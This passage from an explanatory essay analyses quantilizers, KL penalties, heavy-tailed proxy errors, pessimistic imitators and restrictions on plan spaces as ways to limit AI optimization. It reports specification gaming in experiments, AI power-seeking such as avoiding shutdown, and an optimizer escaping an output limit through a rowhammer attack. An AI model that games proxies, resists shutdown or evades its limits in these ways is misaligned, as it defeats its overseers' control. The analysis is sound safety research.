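The bound on cost assumes that whatever the proxy omits is harmful. Carey, who also tested quantilizers in simulated environments, drops this assumption. He treats a plan's true value as the sum of its proxy score and a hidden value, which can be positive or negative, and assumes that the hidden value of human demonstrations averages at least −k.

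If a plan's hidden value can be positive but never more than c, a quantilizer still has a weaker guarantee: its average hidden value is at least −k/q − c(1 − q)/q. The second term is there because hidden benefits can offset hidden harms in the base distribution but not in the quantilizer's selection. Suppose 90% of people's plans have a hidden benefit of 1 point and the other 10% have a hidden harm of 9 points, so the average hidden value is zero. If the harmful 10% also have the highest proxy scores, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses only from them and loses 9 points every time.

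There is no case for quantilization if hidden harm has a limit but hidden benefit does not. The system can then maximize the proxy and accept the limited harm, or imitate people and keep whatever hidden benefits their behavior has. Carey proves that the better of these two strategies has a guarantee at least as good as that of any other strategy.

When hidden value has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of people has any guarantee. Any other strategy must choose some plan more often than people do and another less often. If the first plan does enormous hidden harm and the second does equally enormous hidden good, the two may balance in human behavior, but the new strategy would produce more of the harm and less of the good.

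This last case is realistic for a system that acts freely in the world, because everyday actions can have large long-run consequences, good and bad, that nobody can trace. People may be fairly safe to imitate only because these consequences roughly cancel out. MIRI likewise reports that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. Taylor's assumption is easier to defend for a narrow task, such as designing a bridge, where the system's designers can list most of the benefits and worry mainly about damage.

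### Many decisions in a row

Taylor's factor applies to one choice. If an agent quantilizes each of ten successive choices with q = 0.1, some sequences of ten become 10 billion times as likely as they were under the base distribution. If the agent instead quantilizes once, over complete sequences, the factor stays at 10, but the selection is weak. Picking the top tenth applies 3.3 bits of selection pressure to the whole sequence, which averages 0.033 bits per decision if there are 100 decisions.

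The factor need not compound if the harms from separate decisions just add up. If every decision has at most 10 times the expected harm it would have under the base distribution, so does their total. But harm can also come from a combination of decisions. Imagine an AI that buys or sells one share each minute, with even odds of each under the base distribution. Another computer records every purchase as a 0 and every sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the file as a program. An AI could spell out a dangerous program by making each trade it needed only twice as likely as under the base distribution, so no single trade would look unusual. A quantilizer that judged each trade by that minute's profit would have no reason to do this. The example is far-fetched, but it has the same structure as the approved commands that together leak customer records.

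LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of posts on the subject, lists several attempts to extend the idea. One, by Vanessa Kosoy in 2018, concerns Markov decision processes, which are models where a system's next state depends only on its current state and the action taken. Kosoy assumes that the hidden penalty depends on the states the system visits and adds up over time, with later penalties counting for less.

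The guarantee then depends on how much time the system spends in each state compared with a trusted policy. If the trusted policy spends 1% of its time in a state and the new policy spends 5%, the penalties from that state may be five times as large. Kosoy's method finds the policy with the highest reward after subtracting a term proportional to the largest such ratio across all states. It does not multiply the ratios for successive decisions, so the guarantee can still be useful for a long task.

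Kosoy proves that, with the usual kind of discounting, there is always a policy of this type that looks only at the current state. An algorithm can compute it in time polynomial in the size of the problem, much as for ordinary optimization. The result requires a known model with finitely many states, and every harm has to belong to a state. To cover the share-trading example, the state would have to include the contents of the file, which can take 2^1,000,000 forms.

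### Where the base distribution comes from

All these guarantees are relative to the base distribution. If one human plan in 10 million causes a disaster, a 0.001-quantilizer could cause a disaster in one of every 10,000 attempts, which may be far too often for a system that acts thousands of times a day. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from, and how anyone would estimate its average error.

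The obvious candidate now is a language model trained to imitate people. Engineers could draw 1,000 plans from it, rank them, and choose at random from the best 100. But a proponent of risk-averse AI, a different design, calls training a quantilizer an open problem in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization. Drawing samples is easy when q is 0.1, but when q is one in a million, the system must draw and score about a million plans to find a single one in the top fraction. A designer who wants that much optimization pressure would rather train a system to find such plans directly, and it is much less clear how to make that system choose among them in the right proportions.

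A learned base distribution also adds its own errors. If the model produces a harmful plan ten times as often as people do, the ceiling on that plan's probability is ten times as high as the designers think. Fiction in the training data could easily have this effect, because characters in thrillers carry out harmful plans more often than real people do.

The base distribution also determines whether a quantilizer will delegate its task to a maximizer. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution. If one human plan in a million involves building a powerful maximizer, a 0.01-quantilizer will build one at most once in 10,000 attempts, which is an improvement on the satisficer. But human programmers routinely use ordinary optimization software, so milder forms of delegation would not be rare in a base distribution of their plans. Demski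 and Garrabrant add that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method of choosing when it improves itself or builds new agents.

### Turning down q

Designers must also choose q. *Embedded Agency* gives it as c/r, where c is the average error under the base distribution and r is the average overestimate the designers can accept. In the sales example, c is 1, so designers who could accept an average overestimate of 2 would set q to 0.5, which is also the setting with the highest true value in that example.

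In practice nobody knows c, and people will be tempted to choose q by trial and error. Demski and Garrabrant warn that lowering q will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until there is a "(possibly sudden) failure". Each time designers halve q, they double the upper limit on hidden cost. The proxy score improves at every step, and the true value may also improve at first.

Suppose the highest-scoring plan is catastrophic and has a base probability of one in 1,000. When q is 0.1, the quantilizer picks it 1% of the time, and 20 test runs have an 82% chance of missing it. The quantilizer picks it 10% of the time when q is 0.01, and every time when q is 0.001. Good results at one setting are therefore weak evidence that a lower q is safe. Demski and Garrabrant observe that the proxy may not visibly break down under weak optimization, because only a stronger search reaches the region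 where it fails. The programmers' patches in Yudkowsky's happiness story had the same problem, although there the AI's growing intelligence exposed the failure.

### Power-seeking

Researchers worry that an AI might seek power, for instance by avoiding shutdown, and a milder search is supposed to make such extreme strategies less attractive. Alexander Turner's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) and his thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggest that mildness alone may not help. The results concern retargetable decision rules, which favor different outcomes when the scores assigned to those outcomes change. Roughly, if far more outcomes are open to a system that keeps its power than to one that gives it up, such a rule will favor keeping power under most ways of assigning the scores.

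Suppose, for example, that a system can reach 100 outcomes and is still running in all but one, shutdown. Take any 100 different scores and assign them to the outcomes in every possible order. A maximizer picks the highest-scoring outcome, which is shutdown in 1% of the assignments. A satisficer that picks at random among all outcomes above a threshold also chooses shutdown 1% of the time on average, since it treats the outcomes alike except for their scores. So does a quantilizer whose base distribution gives every outcome the same probability.

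Turner's results for quantilizers depend on a uniform base distribution. In the example, a system that ignored the scores and chose at random would also keep running 99% of the time, so the base distribution was already unsafe in this respect. If the designers instead used human behavior as the base, and people in the system's position accepted shutdown 90% of the time when asked, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 would refuse at most 20% of the time, whatever the scores. Turner's results are therefore strong evidence against satisficing over an unweighted list of options, but they provide little evidence about quantilizing human plans. The theorems also count ways of assigning scores and do not assume that engineers are equally likely to choose each one.

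### KL penalties and rare, large errors

Developers of language models usually use a KL penalty instead, and the best policy under that penalty is the base distribution reweighted by score. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this reweighting as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the scores as the evidence. Training approximates the updated distribution.

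Unlike the quantilizer, this update sets no fixed limit on the factor by which a plan can become more likely. If scores are unbounded, that factor is too. Whether this matters depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that relaxing the KL penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high true value if errors are light-tailed, meaning that the chance of a large error shrinks at least exponentially with its size. If that chance shrinks more slowly, the errors are heavy-tailed, and some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy score while doing no better than the base model. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

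The reason is that doing something very unusual on rare occasions adds little to KL divergence. Suppose a policy copies the base model 99.9% of the time and chooses plans with a proxy score of at least a million the other 0.1% of the time. This raises its average score by about 1,000 points or more.

With a light tail, the base probability of scoring above t might be e⁻ᵗ. Plans that score a million are then so rare that the policy's KL divergence, measured with natural logarithms, is about 1,000, and the penalty grows in step with the gain. With a heavy tail, the probability might be 1/t², so such plans turn up once in a trillion draws and the divergence is only about 0.02. Even if β, the weight on the penalty, were 1,000, the policy would gain 1,000 points for a penalty of 20. If those scores result from errors in the proxy, the true value has hardly changed.

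Such a policy wastes effort if its rare plans are useless, but it could be disastrous if they are harmful. It carries them out once in 1,000 attempts, a billion times as often as the base model does. A 0.1-quantilizer could make them at most 10 times as likely as they are under the base model. Its guarantee also holds under heavy tails, as long as the proxy's average error under the base distribution is finite.

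El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, without starting from the KL penalty. They prove that Goodhart's law depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the true goal and the measure. When that tail is long, optimizing the measure is more likely to work against the goal.

Kwa and colleagues searched for high-scoring text to measure the tails of reward models, the models that score outputs during training. The results were consistent with light-tailed errors, so their theorem does not imply that current training with KL penalties must fail in this way. They still expect that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors, because such distributions are common in the real world. For example, a score based on profits or on the number of people who see a post can have a few enormous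 values.

### Penalties toward a learned imitator

So far the base distribution has represented the behavior designers trust, but in practice the penalty measures distance from a model that imitates this behavior. Cohen and colleagues, in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), show that the difference between the trusted behavior and the imitation can make the penalty fail, even when the imitator makes perfect inferences from its data.

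The Bayesian imitator keeps many hypotheses about how the trusted person behaves and weights each by its probability. However long it watches, it cannot entirely rule out some odd hypotheses about situations that have not yet arisen. Suppose it gives a one-in-a-million probability to the hypothesis that, on the first day of some unprecedented event, the person would start doing whatever raises the proxy score.

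A system that optimizes the score can wait for that day and then act as the odd hypothesis predicts. The total KL divergence from the imitator is at most the natural logarithm of a million, about 13.8, whether the system continues for ten steps or ten thousand. The first steps add most of the divergence because the imitator assigns them low probability. They are also evidence for the odd hypothesis, so the imitator soon assigns high probability to further steps of the same kind, and those add almost nothing. The person would never have acted this way, so a penalty that measured divergence from the actual person would have been infinite.

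Quantilizing over complete sequences would limit this problem without removing it. The odd behavior starts with a probability of one in a million, so a 0.01-quantilizer could raise that to one in 10,000. With a small enough q, the system could choose the odd behavior every time.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which they take from earlier work on imitation. It gives each action the lowest probability that any reasonably plausible remaining hypothesis assigns to it. Suppose one hypothesis gives action A a probability of 90% and action B 10%, while another gives A 20% and B 80%. The pessimistic imitator gives A 20% and B 10%. These add up to 30%, and with the remaining 70% probability the system asks a person instead of acting on its own.

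Cohen and colleagues sum up the new principle as "Don't do anything I might never do". They prove that a KL penalty toward the imitator constrains the system at least as strongly as a penalty toward the trusted person, provided the imitator counts enough hypotheses as plausible. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which sets out the theory of this imitator, also bounds how far its behavior can drift from the demonstrator's. The main term of the bound grows as the two-thirds power of the number of steps, so a task 1,000 times as long allows 100 times as much total divergence, or a tenth as much per step.

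Even a penalty as strong as one toward the trusted person has the weakness that Kwa and colleagues identified, because their result does not depend on a faulty imitator. The pessimistic imitator also needs someone available to answer its questions, which Cohen and colleagues accept may be a significant drawback. The questions would come most often in situations unlike any the imitator has seen, where its hypotheses disagree most. Those are also the situations where people might most want a plan they could not have found themselves.

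## How the two limits relate and combine

One way of restricting an AI's plans comes close to limiting its search with a quantilizer. Suppose an AI searches without limit but can output only n bits, so it has 2ⁿ possible messages. There is an argument that this AI performs about as well, on any goal, as a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ, give or take a fixed number of bits.

### Limited output as limited search

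Suppose people steer a robot by joystick and make coffee in half of their attempts. Engineers train a model to imitate them. A 0.25-quantilizer that uses this model as its base distribution picks from the best quarter of attempts. Since half of all attempts succeed, it always makes coffee.

If a perfect optimizer can control the same model only by choosing one of four random seeds, the numbers that fix the model's random choices, it has 2 bits of control. At least one of the four seeds leads to coffee 94% of the time. With 4 bits, the optimizer has sixteen seeds, and all of them fail only once in 65,536 times, which makes it almost as reliable as the quantilizer.

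One half of the general proof shows that the quantilizer does at least as well as the optimizer. It assumes that the base distribution favors short programs, so that any plan an n-bit program can describe has a base probability of at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾, where c is a constant. The best plan that the optimizer could output, together with everything that scores higher, then makes up at least that share of the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ therefore never picks anything worse than that plan. It needs c more bits of optimization pressure than the optimizer has bits of output.

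The other half shows that the optimizer does at least as well as the quantilizer. A pseudo-random generator, a fixed program whose output looks random, can produce a numbered list of plans drawn from the base distribution. About one in 2ⁿ of these plans falls in the quantilizer's top fraction. A list of 8 × 2ⁿ plans has about a one in 3,000 chance of containing no such plan. If it does contain one, the best plan on the list is on average at least as good as a random pick from the top fraction. The optimizer can identify that best plan by sending its number, which takes n + 3 bits. It must also send the generator and an instruction to carry out the numbered plan, but their length does not grow with n.

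Both halves depend on the base distribution. Suppose a robot's plan is a sequence of 1,000 left-or-right motor commands, and every sequence is equally likely. A very short program can describe "alternate left and right", but that sequence has a base probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A quantilizer that accepts one sequence in a million will almost certainly miss it, and if nearly all random sequences make the robot twitch on the floor, the quantilizer may find nothing useful. The argument could still work if the robot had access to a computer. A random plan might then type a short program and ignore all the remaining commands, so short programs would be fairly common among random plans.

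Human plans aren't weighted toward short programs in this way either. An ordinary set of construction drawings takes millions of bits to describe, and a short program can describe a plan that no person would choose. The fixed number of bits is also a problem, because if the optimizer had to send a model of human behavior before it could refer to a human plan by number, the model would take far more bits than the number.

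The equivalence is more convincing if the receiver already has the model and the optimizer only picks from the model's samples, as in the coffee example. The optimizer then picks the best of 2ⁿ samples. By Taylor's optimality result, its expected score cannot exceed that of a 2⁻ⁿ-quantilizer, but a few more bits are enough for its score to match the quantilizer's.

### Why equal performance is not equal safety

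The equivalence concerns scores, but two systems with the same average score can do very different amounts of hidden harm. Quantilizers are attractive because they bound that harm. The equivalence therefore does not mean that quantilization adds nothing, even though AI-safety researchers had already considered limiting an AI's inputs and outputs and were not satisfied.

The protection from limiting an optimizer's choice depends on what it chooses from, as well as on how many bits of choice it has. Suppose an optimizer may write one message of 300 characters, or 2,400 bits at 8 bits per character. It can choose the message most likely to persuade an operator to do something harmful, even if no person would have written it. The length limit gives some protection relative to random short programs, but designers have no reason to trust such programs. If the optimizer could choose only among 1,024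 messages sampled from a model of careful employees, a harmful message would be at most 1,024 times as likely as under that model.

A perfect optimizer with a 2-bit output still runs a strong search, and its hardware may offer other ways to affect the world. To escape its output limit, it might use something like rowhammer, a known attack that repeatedly accesses rows of computer memory until bits in neighboring rows flip. A quantilizer that samples and scores a few human-like plans may contain no search capable of finding such an attack.

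Small outputs also add up over time. A yes-or-no answer carries 1 bit, but twenty of them can distinguish about a million possibilities. If the system chooses all twenty for one purpose, it can apply as much optimization pressure as picking the best of a million plans. Limiting each answer therefore does not limit a long conversation, just as quantilizing each decision does not limit the whole sequence.

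### Using both limits at once

Designers can easily combine a restriction with a limited search. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests building a quantilizer by sampling plans and discarding them until one scores above the chosen percentile. Designers could discard forbidden plans in the same step.

This example uses invented figures and the quantilizer bound to estimate how much each limit contributes. Suppose one plan in a million under the base distribution is dangerous, and the dangerous plans score highest. If a restriction removes 99% of the dangerous plans and almost no others, one allowed plan in 100 million is dangerous. Best-of-n then picks a dangerous plan whenever it draws one.

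| Plans drawn | Chance of a dangerous choice without the restriction | Chance with the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 100 million | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 1 billion | Almost 100% | Over 99.99% |

The restriction lets the system draw 100 times as many plans for the same risk, or 6.6 more bits of optimization pressure. A developer who later multiplies the number of draws by 100 cancels this benefit. A restriction that removes a fixed share of the dangerous plans therefore cannot protect against a search that keeps getting stronger.

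A quantilizer's chance of choosing a dangerous plan is at most the base probability of a dangerous plan divided by q. If designers accept a risk of 0.1% per decision, they can lower q to 0.001 without the restriction and to 0.00001 with it. If the safe plans have normally distributed scores, the average score of the safe plans selected rises from 3.37 to 4.48 standard deviations above the mean. So the restriction increases capability in this example, because it allows a harder search at the same risk.

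Each hundredfold reduction in q multiplies the limit on risk by 100 but improves performance by less than the previous one. Under the same normal distribution, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.001 adds 1.61 standard deviations, while lowering it from 0.001 to 0.00001 adds only 1.11.

A risk of 0.1% per decision also becomes serious when the system makes many decisions. Over 1,000 decisions, the individual limits on risk add up to 100%, so they no longer guarantee anything. If the decisions are independent and each carries the full 0.1% risk, the system has a 63% chance of choosing a dangerous plan at least once.

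To keep the total risk at 0.1%, designers could allow a risk of one in a million per decision. Without the restriction, this requires q = 1, so the system can only copy the base distribution. With the restriction, q can be 0.01, which allows some optimization and gives an average of 2.67 standard deviations. But over 100,000 decisions, keeping the same total risk would again leave no room for optimization, even with the restriction.

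These calculations depend on how common dangerous plans are, which designers would struggle to estimate. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one plan in a million is dangerous, reviewers would have to examine about 3 million sampled plans and find none dangerous. For one in 100 million, they would have to examine about 300 million. They would also have to recognize every dangerous plan they saw, which they might not if the system is strongly uncontainable.

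The assumption that dangerous plans tend to score highly is pessimistic. If they had the same range of scores as safe plans, a harder search would be no more likely to select one. But the dangerous plans that survive a restriction are probably the ones its designers failed to foresee. *Embedded Agency* argues that a rich and large enough space is bound to contain some elements that implement adversarial strategies. A strong search among the allowed plans may find those elements even when the restriction has removed nearly all the familiar dangers. Limiting the search gives some protection against them even if nobody has identified them.

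### When a restriction makes things worse

A restriction makes a random allowed plan safer only if it removes a larger share of the dangerous plans than of all plans. Suppose a fraction d of the base distribution is dangerous, and a restriction removes a share r of the dangerous plans and a share s of all plans. The dangerous fraction of what remains is d(1 − r)/(1 − s), which is less than d only when r > s. For example, a restriction that removes half of the dangerous plans but 80% of all plans makes dangerous plans 2.5 times as common among those that remain.

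This can happen with rules that sound harmless. The table uses the earlier example of four plans for raising a company's sales. It shows how a 0.1-quantilizer responds to three rules if designers apply each rule before ranking the plans.

| Rule | What the quantilizer chooses | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Misleads customers or redesigns the product, with even odds | 9 | −1 |
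| Do not mislead customers | Redesigns the product | 8 | 8 |
| Do not change the product or what customers are told about it | Emails existing customers | 5 | 5 |
| Do not leave things as they are | Misleads customers | 10 | −10 |

The last rule removes only a useless plan. But that plan made up half of the base distribution, so the misleading plan's share doubles from 5% to 10%, enough to fill the whole top tenth. Designers could cancel the effect by raising q to 0.2. If they leave q at 0.1, the rule in effect adds 1 bit of optimization pressure.

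Strict whitelists raise the same problem on a larger scale. If a whitelist allows only 1% of the base distribution, the allowed plans become on average 100 times as likely. Adding a 0.01-quantilizer can make some of them 10,000 times as likely as in the base distribution. Designers can then no longer rely on the base distribution's safety, so they need separate evidence that the allowed plans are safe on average.

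The table also shows that a restriction reduces capability only slightly if, and only if, it leaves the best safe plans available, however many others it removes. Redesigning the product has a base probability of just 10%, but the rule that excludes both it and misleading customers lowers the true value from 8 to 5. Excluding the plan to change nothing removes five times as much of the base distribution without removing anything useful.

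To judge a restriction, designers need to know whether it removes the dangerous plans and keeps the best safe ones, not just how many plans it removes. If people have never thought of the best safe plan, a whitelist will probably exclude it, and a base distribution of human plans may give it a very low probability. The AI can then lose the same capability under either limit.

MIRI also describes a more selective combination, targeted-impact quantilization, in which designers specify a domain where the system should have little impact, rather than requiring little impact everywhere. MIRI's example of an unintended result is an AI that tries to make money on the stock market and causes a crash. Designers might limit such a system's effect on the market as a whole while letting it make large profits, but they would have to know in advance that the market needed protecting.

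### Mild optimization, low impact and small tasks

Yudkowsky argues for combining mild optimization with two other safeguards, because each leaves a gap that another may cover. A low-impact system tries to change little apart from its task. If its task is to paint a car pink and it optimizes as hard as it can, it will also try to drive every other effect as close to zero as possible. This could have strange results, and if the measure of impact has even a subtle flaw, a hard search may find it. A mild optimizer would accept a reasonably low impact, so it would be less likely to find such a flaw.

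Mild optimization also leaves a gap, because a plan that takes little effort can still have enormous effects, such as covering the galaxy with pink cars. Yudkowsky points out that a sufficiently advanced human might get lazy and build a powerful AI because that was easier than doing the work. He therefore wants the limit on an AI's optimization to include the optimization done by any system it creates. A low-impact penalty could help by ruling out easy plans with large consequences.

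The remaining safeguard, a small task whose score has an achievable maximum, does not by itself limit a system's effort. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* adds that a bounded goal does not make the whole system bounded, since a subprocess might still optimize memory efficiency as far as possible. But a bounded goal makes other safety features more feasible and more useful. The related entry *Task AGI* lists low impact, mild optimization and conservatism among the problems involved in building a safe system of this kind.

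Yudkowsky's general advice is to try to make each part safe by itself, then assume it has a flaw and design the other parts to cope. He also warns against leaving known flaws in place because there are backups. This is good engineering advice, but it doesn't establish how much protection the combination gives. An unforeseen plan that looks mild, low in impact and appropriate to the task will get past all three safeguards.

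### Incentives and rules for people

Economists have studied two similar limits on employees: weaker rewards for measured performance and restrictions on what employees do. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain when each makes sense. Their starting point is that most jobs involve several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. For example, if a school pays teachers by their students' test scores, teachers may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

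Holmstrom and Milgrom model a homeowner who hires a contractor to renovate a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not whether the contractor is careful and gives good advice. The model assumes that the job is worthless if the contractor neglects these unmeasured qualities entirely. It also assumes that the contractor will willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed payment and doesn't mind how that work is divided. If the homeowner pays a bonus for speed, the contractor puts all effort into speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that, among contracts that pay a fixed sum plus a multiple of measured performance, the best one pays only the fixed sum.

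Bengt Holmstrom learned a related lesson from his experience of a failed attempt to make a company's factories pay a market-like price for the money they borrowed. In his Nobel lecture, Holmstrom (2018) concludes that strong financial incentives inside firms can be very dysfunctional.

Holmstrom and Milgrom then ask which personal activities an employer should allow during working hours. As an invented example, suppose an hour of work is worth $10 to the firm, and t hours of personal calls are worth 16t − 4t² dollars to the employee. An employee who earns the full $10 for each hour's work will stop after 45 minutes of calls. Those calls are worth $9.75 and the lost work only $7.50, so allowing them makes sense. On a fixed wage, the same employee will talk for two hours, until another minute adds nothing. The calls are worth $16 and the lost work $20, so a ban is better.

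The model therefore predicts that weak incentives and strict rules go together. When performance becomes harder to measure, the employer should weaken the reward for it and forbid more outside activities. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's view, the rigid rules of a bureaucracy can be a sensible response to poor measurement. The forbidden activities need not be the least valuable ones, because workers may also give too much attention to a valuable activity. *The Firm as an Incentive System* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1994) extends the idea by treating strong incentives, workers' ownership of assets and freedom from direct controls as complementary ways to motivate workers.

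Some evidence from business fits this pattern. Researchers found that in the electronics industry, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own salespeople instead of using independent representatives was how hard it was to measure individual sales. In fast food, franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue before costs, while managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentives. Firms may also have had other reasons for these choices.

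If a proxy objective is like a poor measure of performance, the economic theory suggests using a mild search and a restricted plan space together. But the comparison is limited because the employer in the model knows every activity an employee might pursue and can ban any of them, so no option is unforeseen. The bans also direct the employee's attention rather than prevent catastrophe.

Weakening an incentive also works differently on an AI than on people. People work less when their commission falls because they weigh the pay against the effort. If an AI maximizes only one reward, halving that reward doesn't change how it ranks its plans, so it makes the same choice. But under a KL penalty, halving the reward changes the best policy in the same way as doubling β. The AI then weighs reward against staying close to the base distribution, much as people weigh pay against effort.

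Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply the economics to AI by comparing a reward function to a contract that cannot cover every circumstance. A designer may think of "get coffee" as one task when it is two, getting coffee and avoiding harm to the people in the break room. A self-driving car's designers can easily reward speed but find it hard to reward cooperation with other drivers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the designers may need to reward speed less strongly than they could, or sometimes omit an easily measured reward altogether. Both remedies change the relative weights of different goals, so they affect even a system that maximizes.

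They are less optimistic about general restrictions. In their main example, a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room finds a vase in its path. A rule to minimize impact would protect the vase. But if the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, breaking the vase may be right. If the vase is also sacred to those people, breaking it may be wrong after all.

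A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would usually walk around the vase, because laws and social norms supply terms that the contract leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that robust AI alignment will require systems that can read such norms and predict what a community would condemn. A robot with this ability would need fewer explicit rules. But its predictions would still be a proxy for people's actual judgments, and a hard enough search could favor plans that the robot wrongly expected people to accept.

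## Experiments with simulated agents and evolved hardware

Researchers have tested parts of these arguments on circuits, simulated robots and video games. Nearly all the experiments predate today's AI agents. They can isolate a mechanism but can't show how often it operates in a modern system.

### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the experiments that produced the circuit which picked up radio signals from nearby computers. An evolutionary algorithm had to connect ten transistors into an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, and Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator without one.

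The algorithm contained no information about electronics. It used a board of programmable switches to connect the transistors in different ways, measured each circuit's output for two thousandths of a second, and combined high-scoring designs to make the next generation. In early trials Layzell rewarded only oscillation, but oscillation was so unlikely to arise by chance that the search never got started. So he also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was noise.

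Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have amplified radio waves from computers in the laboratory, and these waves were steady enough during the short measurement to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial.

The designers thought of a plan as a way of connecting ten transistors. The real plan space also included the board, the switches and other electrical equipment in the room. Some of Layzell's earlier circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because they used it as a path to ground. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes another evolved circuit, which could tell two waveforms apart only at the laboratory's temperature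 and on one particular chip.

These cases support Yudkowsky's suggestion that a search can surprise people without being smarter than they are. The search was weak in that it understood nothing, but it was not mild, because very few randomly connected circuits would have scored so well.

A milder search might not have avoided the radio. A satisficer might have accepted the radio as readily as an oscillator, since both scored well. A quantilizer would have needed a base distribution of circuits that engineers trusted, which random wiring does not provide.

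Evolving the circuits in a simulator would have been a strong restriction. Bird and Layzell argue that a new kind of sensor cannot in practice evolve there, because the experimenter decides in advance which physical effects, such as radio waves, to include. But it would also have excluded successful designs. When the researchers simulated their working oscillators, including all the stray capacitance they expected, the simulated versions did not oscillate.

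### Restrictions inside simulators

A simulator excludes unmodeled physics, but its own code may allow things its designers didn't intend. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behavior in machine learning. In one, from a 2020 experiment, two teams of agents learned hide-and-seek in a simulated world of boxes, ramps and walls. The first version had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it indefinitely.

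The researchers enclosed the play area and penalized agents for leaving it. This stopped the hiders from running away, but both teams later found other exploits. Seekers learned to ride on top of a box to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents propel themselves even when they were off the ground. Hiders learned to push ramps through the outer walls, where the seekers could not use them.

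In another account, a restriction had blocked a plan that nobody had imagined. Simulated humanoid robots learning to walk usually restart if the torso drops below a set height, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. One team removed this rule while looking for gaits that differed in how long each foot touched the ground. The robot immediately fell over and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground. The researchers had assumed such a gait was impossible.

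The height rule blocked this plan because it excluded a whole region of the plan space. A blacklist of known tricks would have missed the plan. The rule's breadth is a drawback if people want unusual gaits, and Dharna and colleagues note that such resets suppress other solutions that work. They selected their cases for being surprising, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often restrictions fail.

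### A gridworld with one false reward

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues tested a milder search on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile appeared to give a reward of 1 but had a true value of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, which gave a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. An agent could move to a neighboring tile or stay where it was.

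The researchers compared three kinds of agent. The Q-learning agent estimated the value of each action and took the one with the highest estimate, except for the 10% of the time when it acted at random. The softmax agent chose randomly but favored actions with higher estimated values. Their quantilizing agent explored every tile, picked one at random from those whose observed reward met a threshold, and stayed there. Because the threshold was a reward level rather than a share of the tiles, this agent is closer to a satisficer that picks at random than to Taylor's quantilizer.

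The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each.

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

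Q-learning spent almost all its time on the false tile. The quantilizing agent did much better when there were several goals. With four goals and one false tile, a random choice among the five should average 0.72, which is close to the measured results. With two goals, it should average 0.6.

The results with one goal are harder to explain. All three thresholds lie between the reward of an empty tile and that of a goal, so by its definition the agent should choose the goal and the false tile equally often at each threshold, for an average true reward of 0.45. Instead, the true reward fell sharply as the threshold rose. The gap is too large to be chance, so the program probably differed from the definition.

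Even when the average result is good, a single run can go badly because the agent settles on one tile. With four goals, it can be expected to choose the false tile in about one run in five. That may be acceptable in a game, but not if the false tile represents a disaster. Designers who knew which tile was false could have blocked it and let any of these agents search freely.

The softmax results show that randomness alone gives little protection. Everitt and colleagues explain this with an example in which many actions lead to a state with a false reward and only one leads to a good state. An agent that randomizes over actions will usually reach the false reward, while one that randomizes over the two states has an even chance of reaching the good one. Picking at random among high-scoring policies can fail for the same reason, if most of them lead to the same false reward. The protection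 therefore depends on what the designers count as separate plans.

The researchers also prove that an agent needs some assumption about where rewards are false. If any state's reward may be false in any way, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent. Their quantilizing agent does well when good states greatly outnumber false ones. They suggest, but did not test, that this may hold in a boat-racing game where an agent learned to circle and hit the same targets instead of finishing. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so a quantilizer might have to give up just 20% of its score to choose among many winning strategies.

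### Quantilizers trained on human play

Carey tested quantilizers that learned from human demonstrations in three simulated environments. Each quantilizer ranked the demonstrations by proxy score and learned to imitate the top fraction q. Carey compared the quantilizers with an agent that imitated all the demonstrations and one that used reinforcement learning to maximize the proxy.

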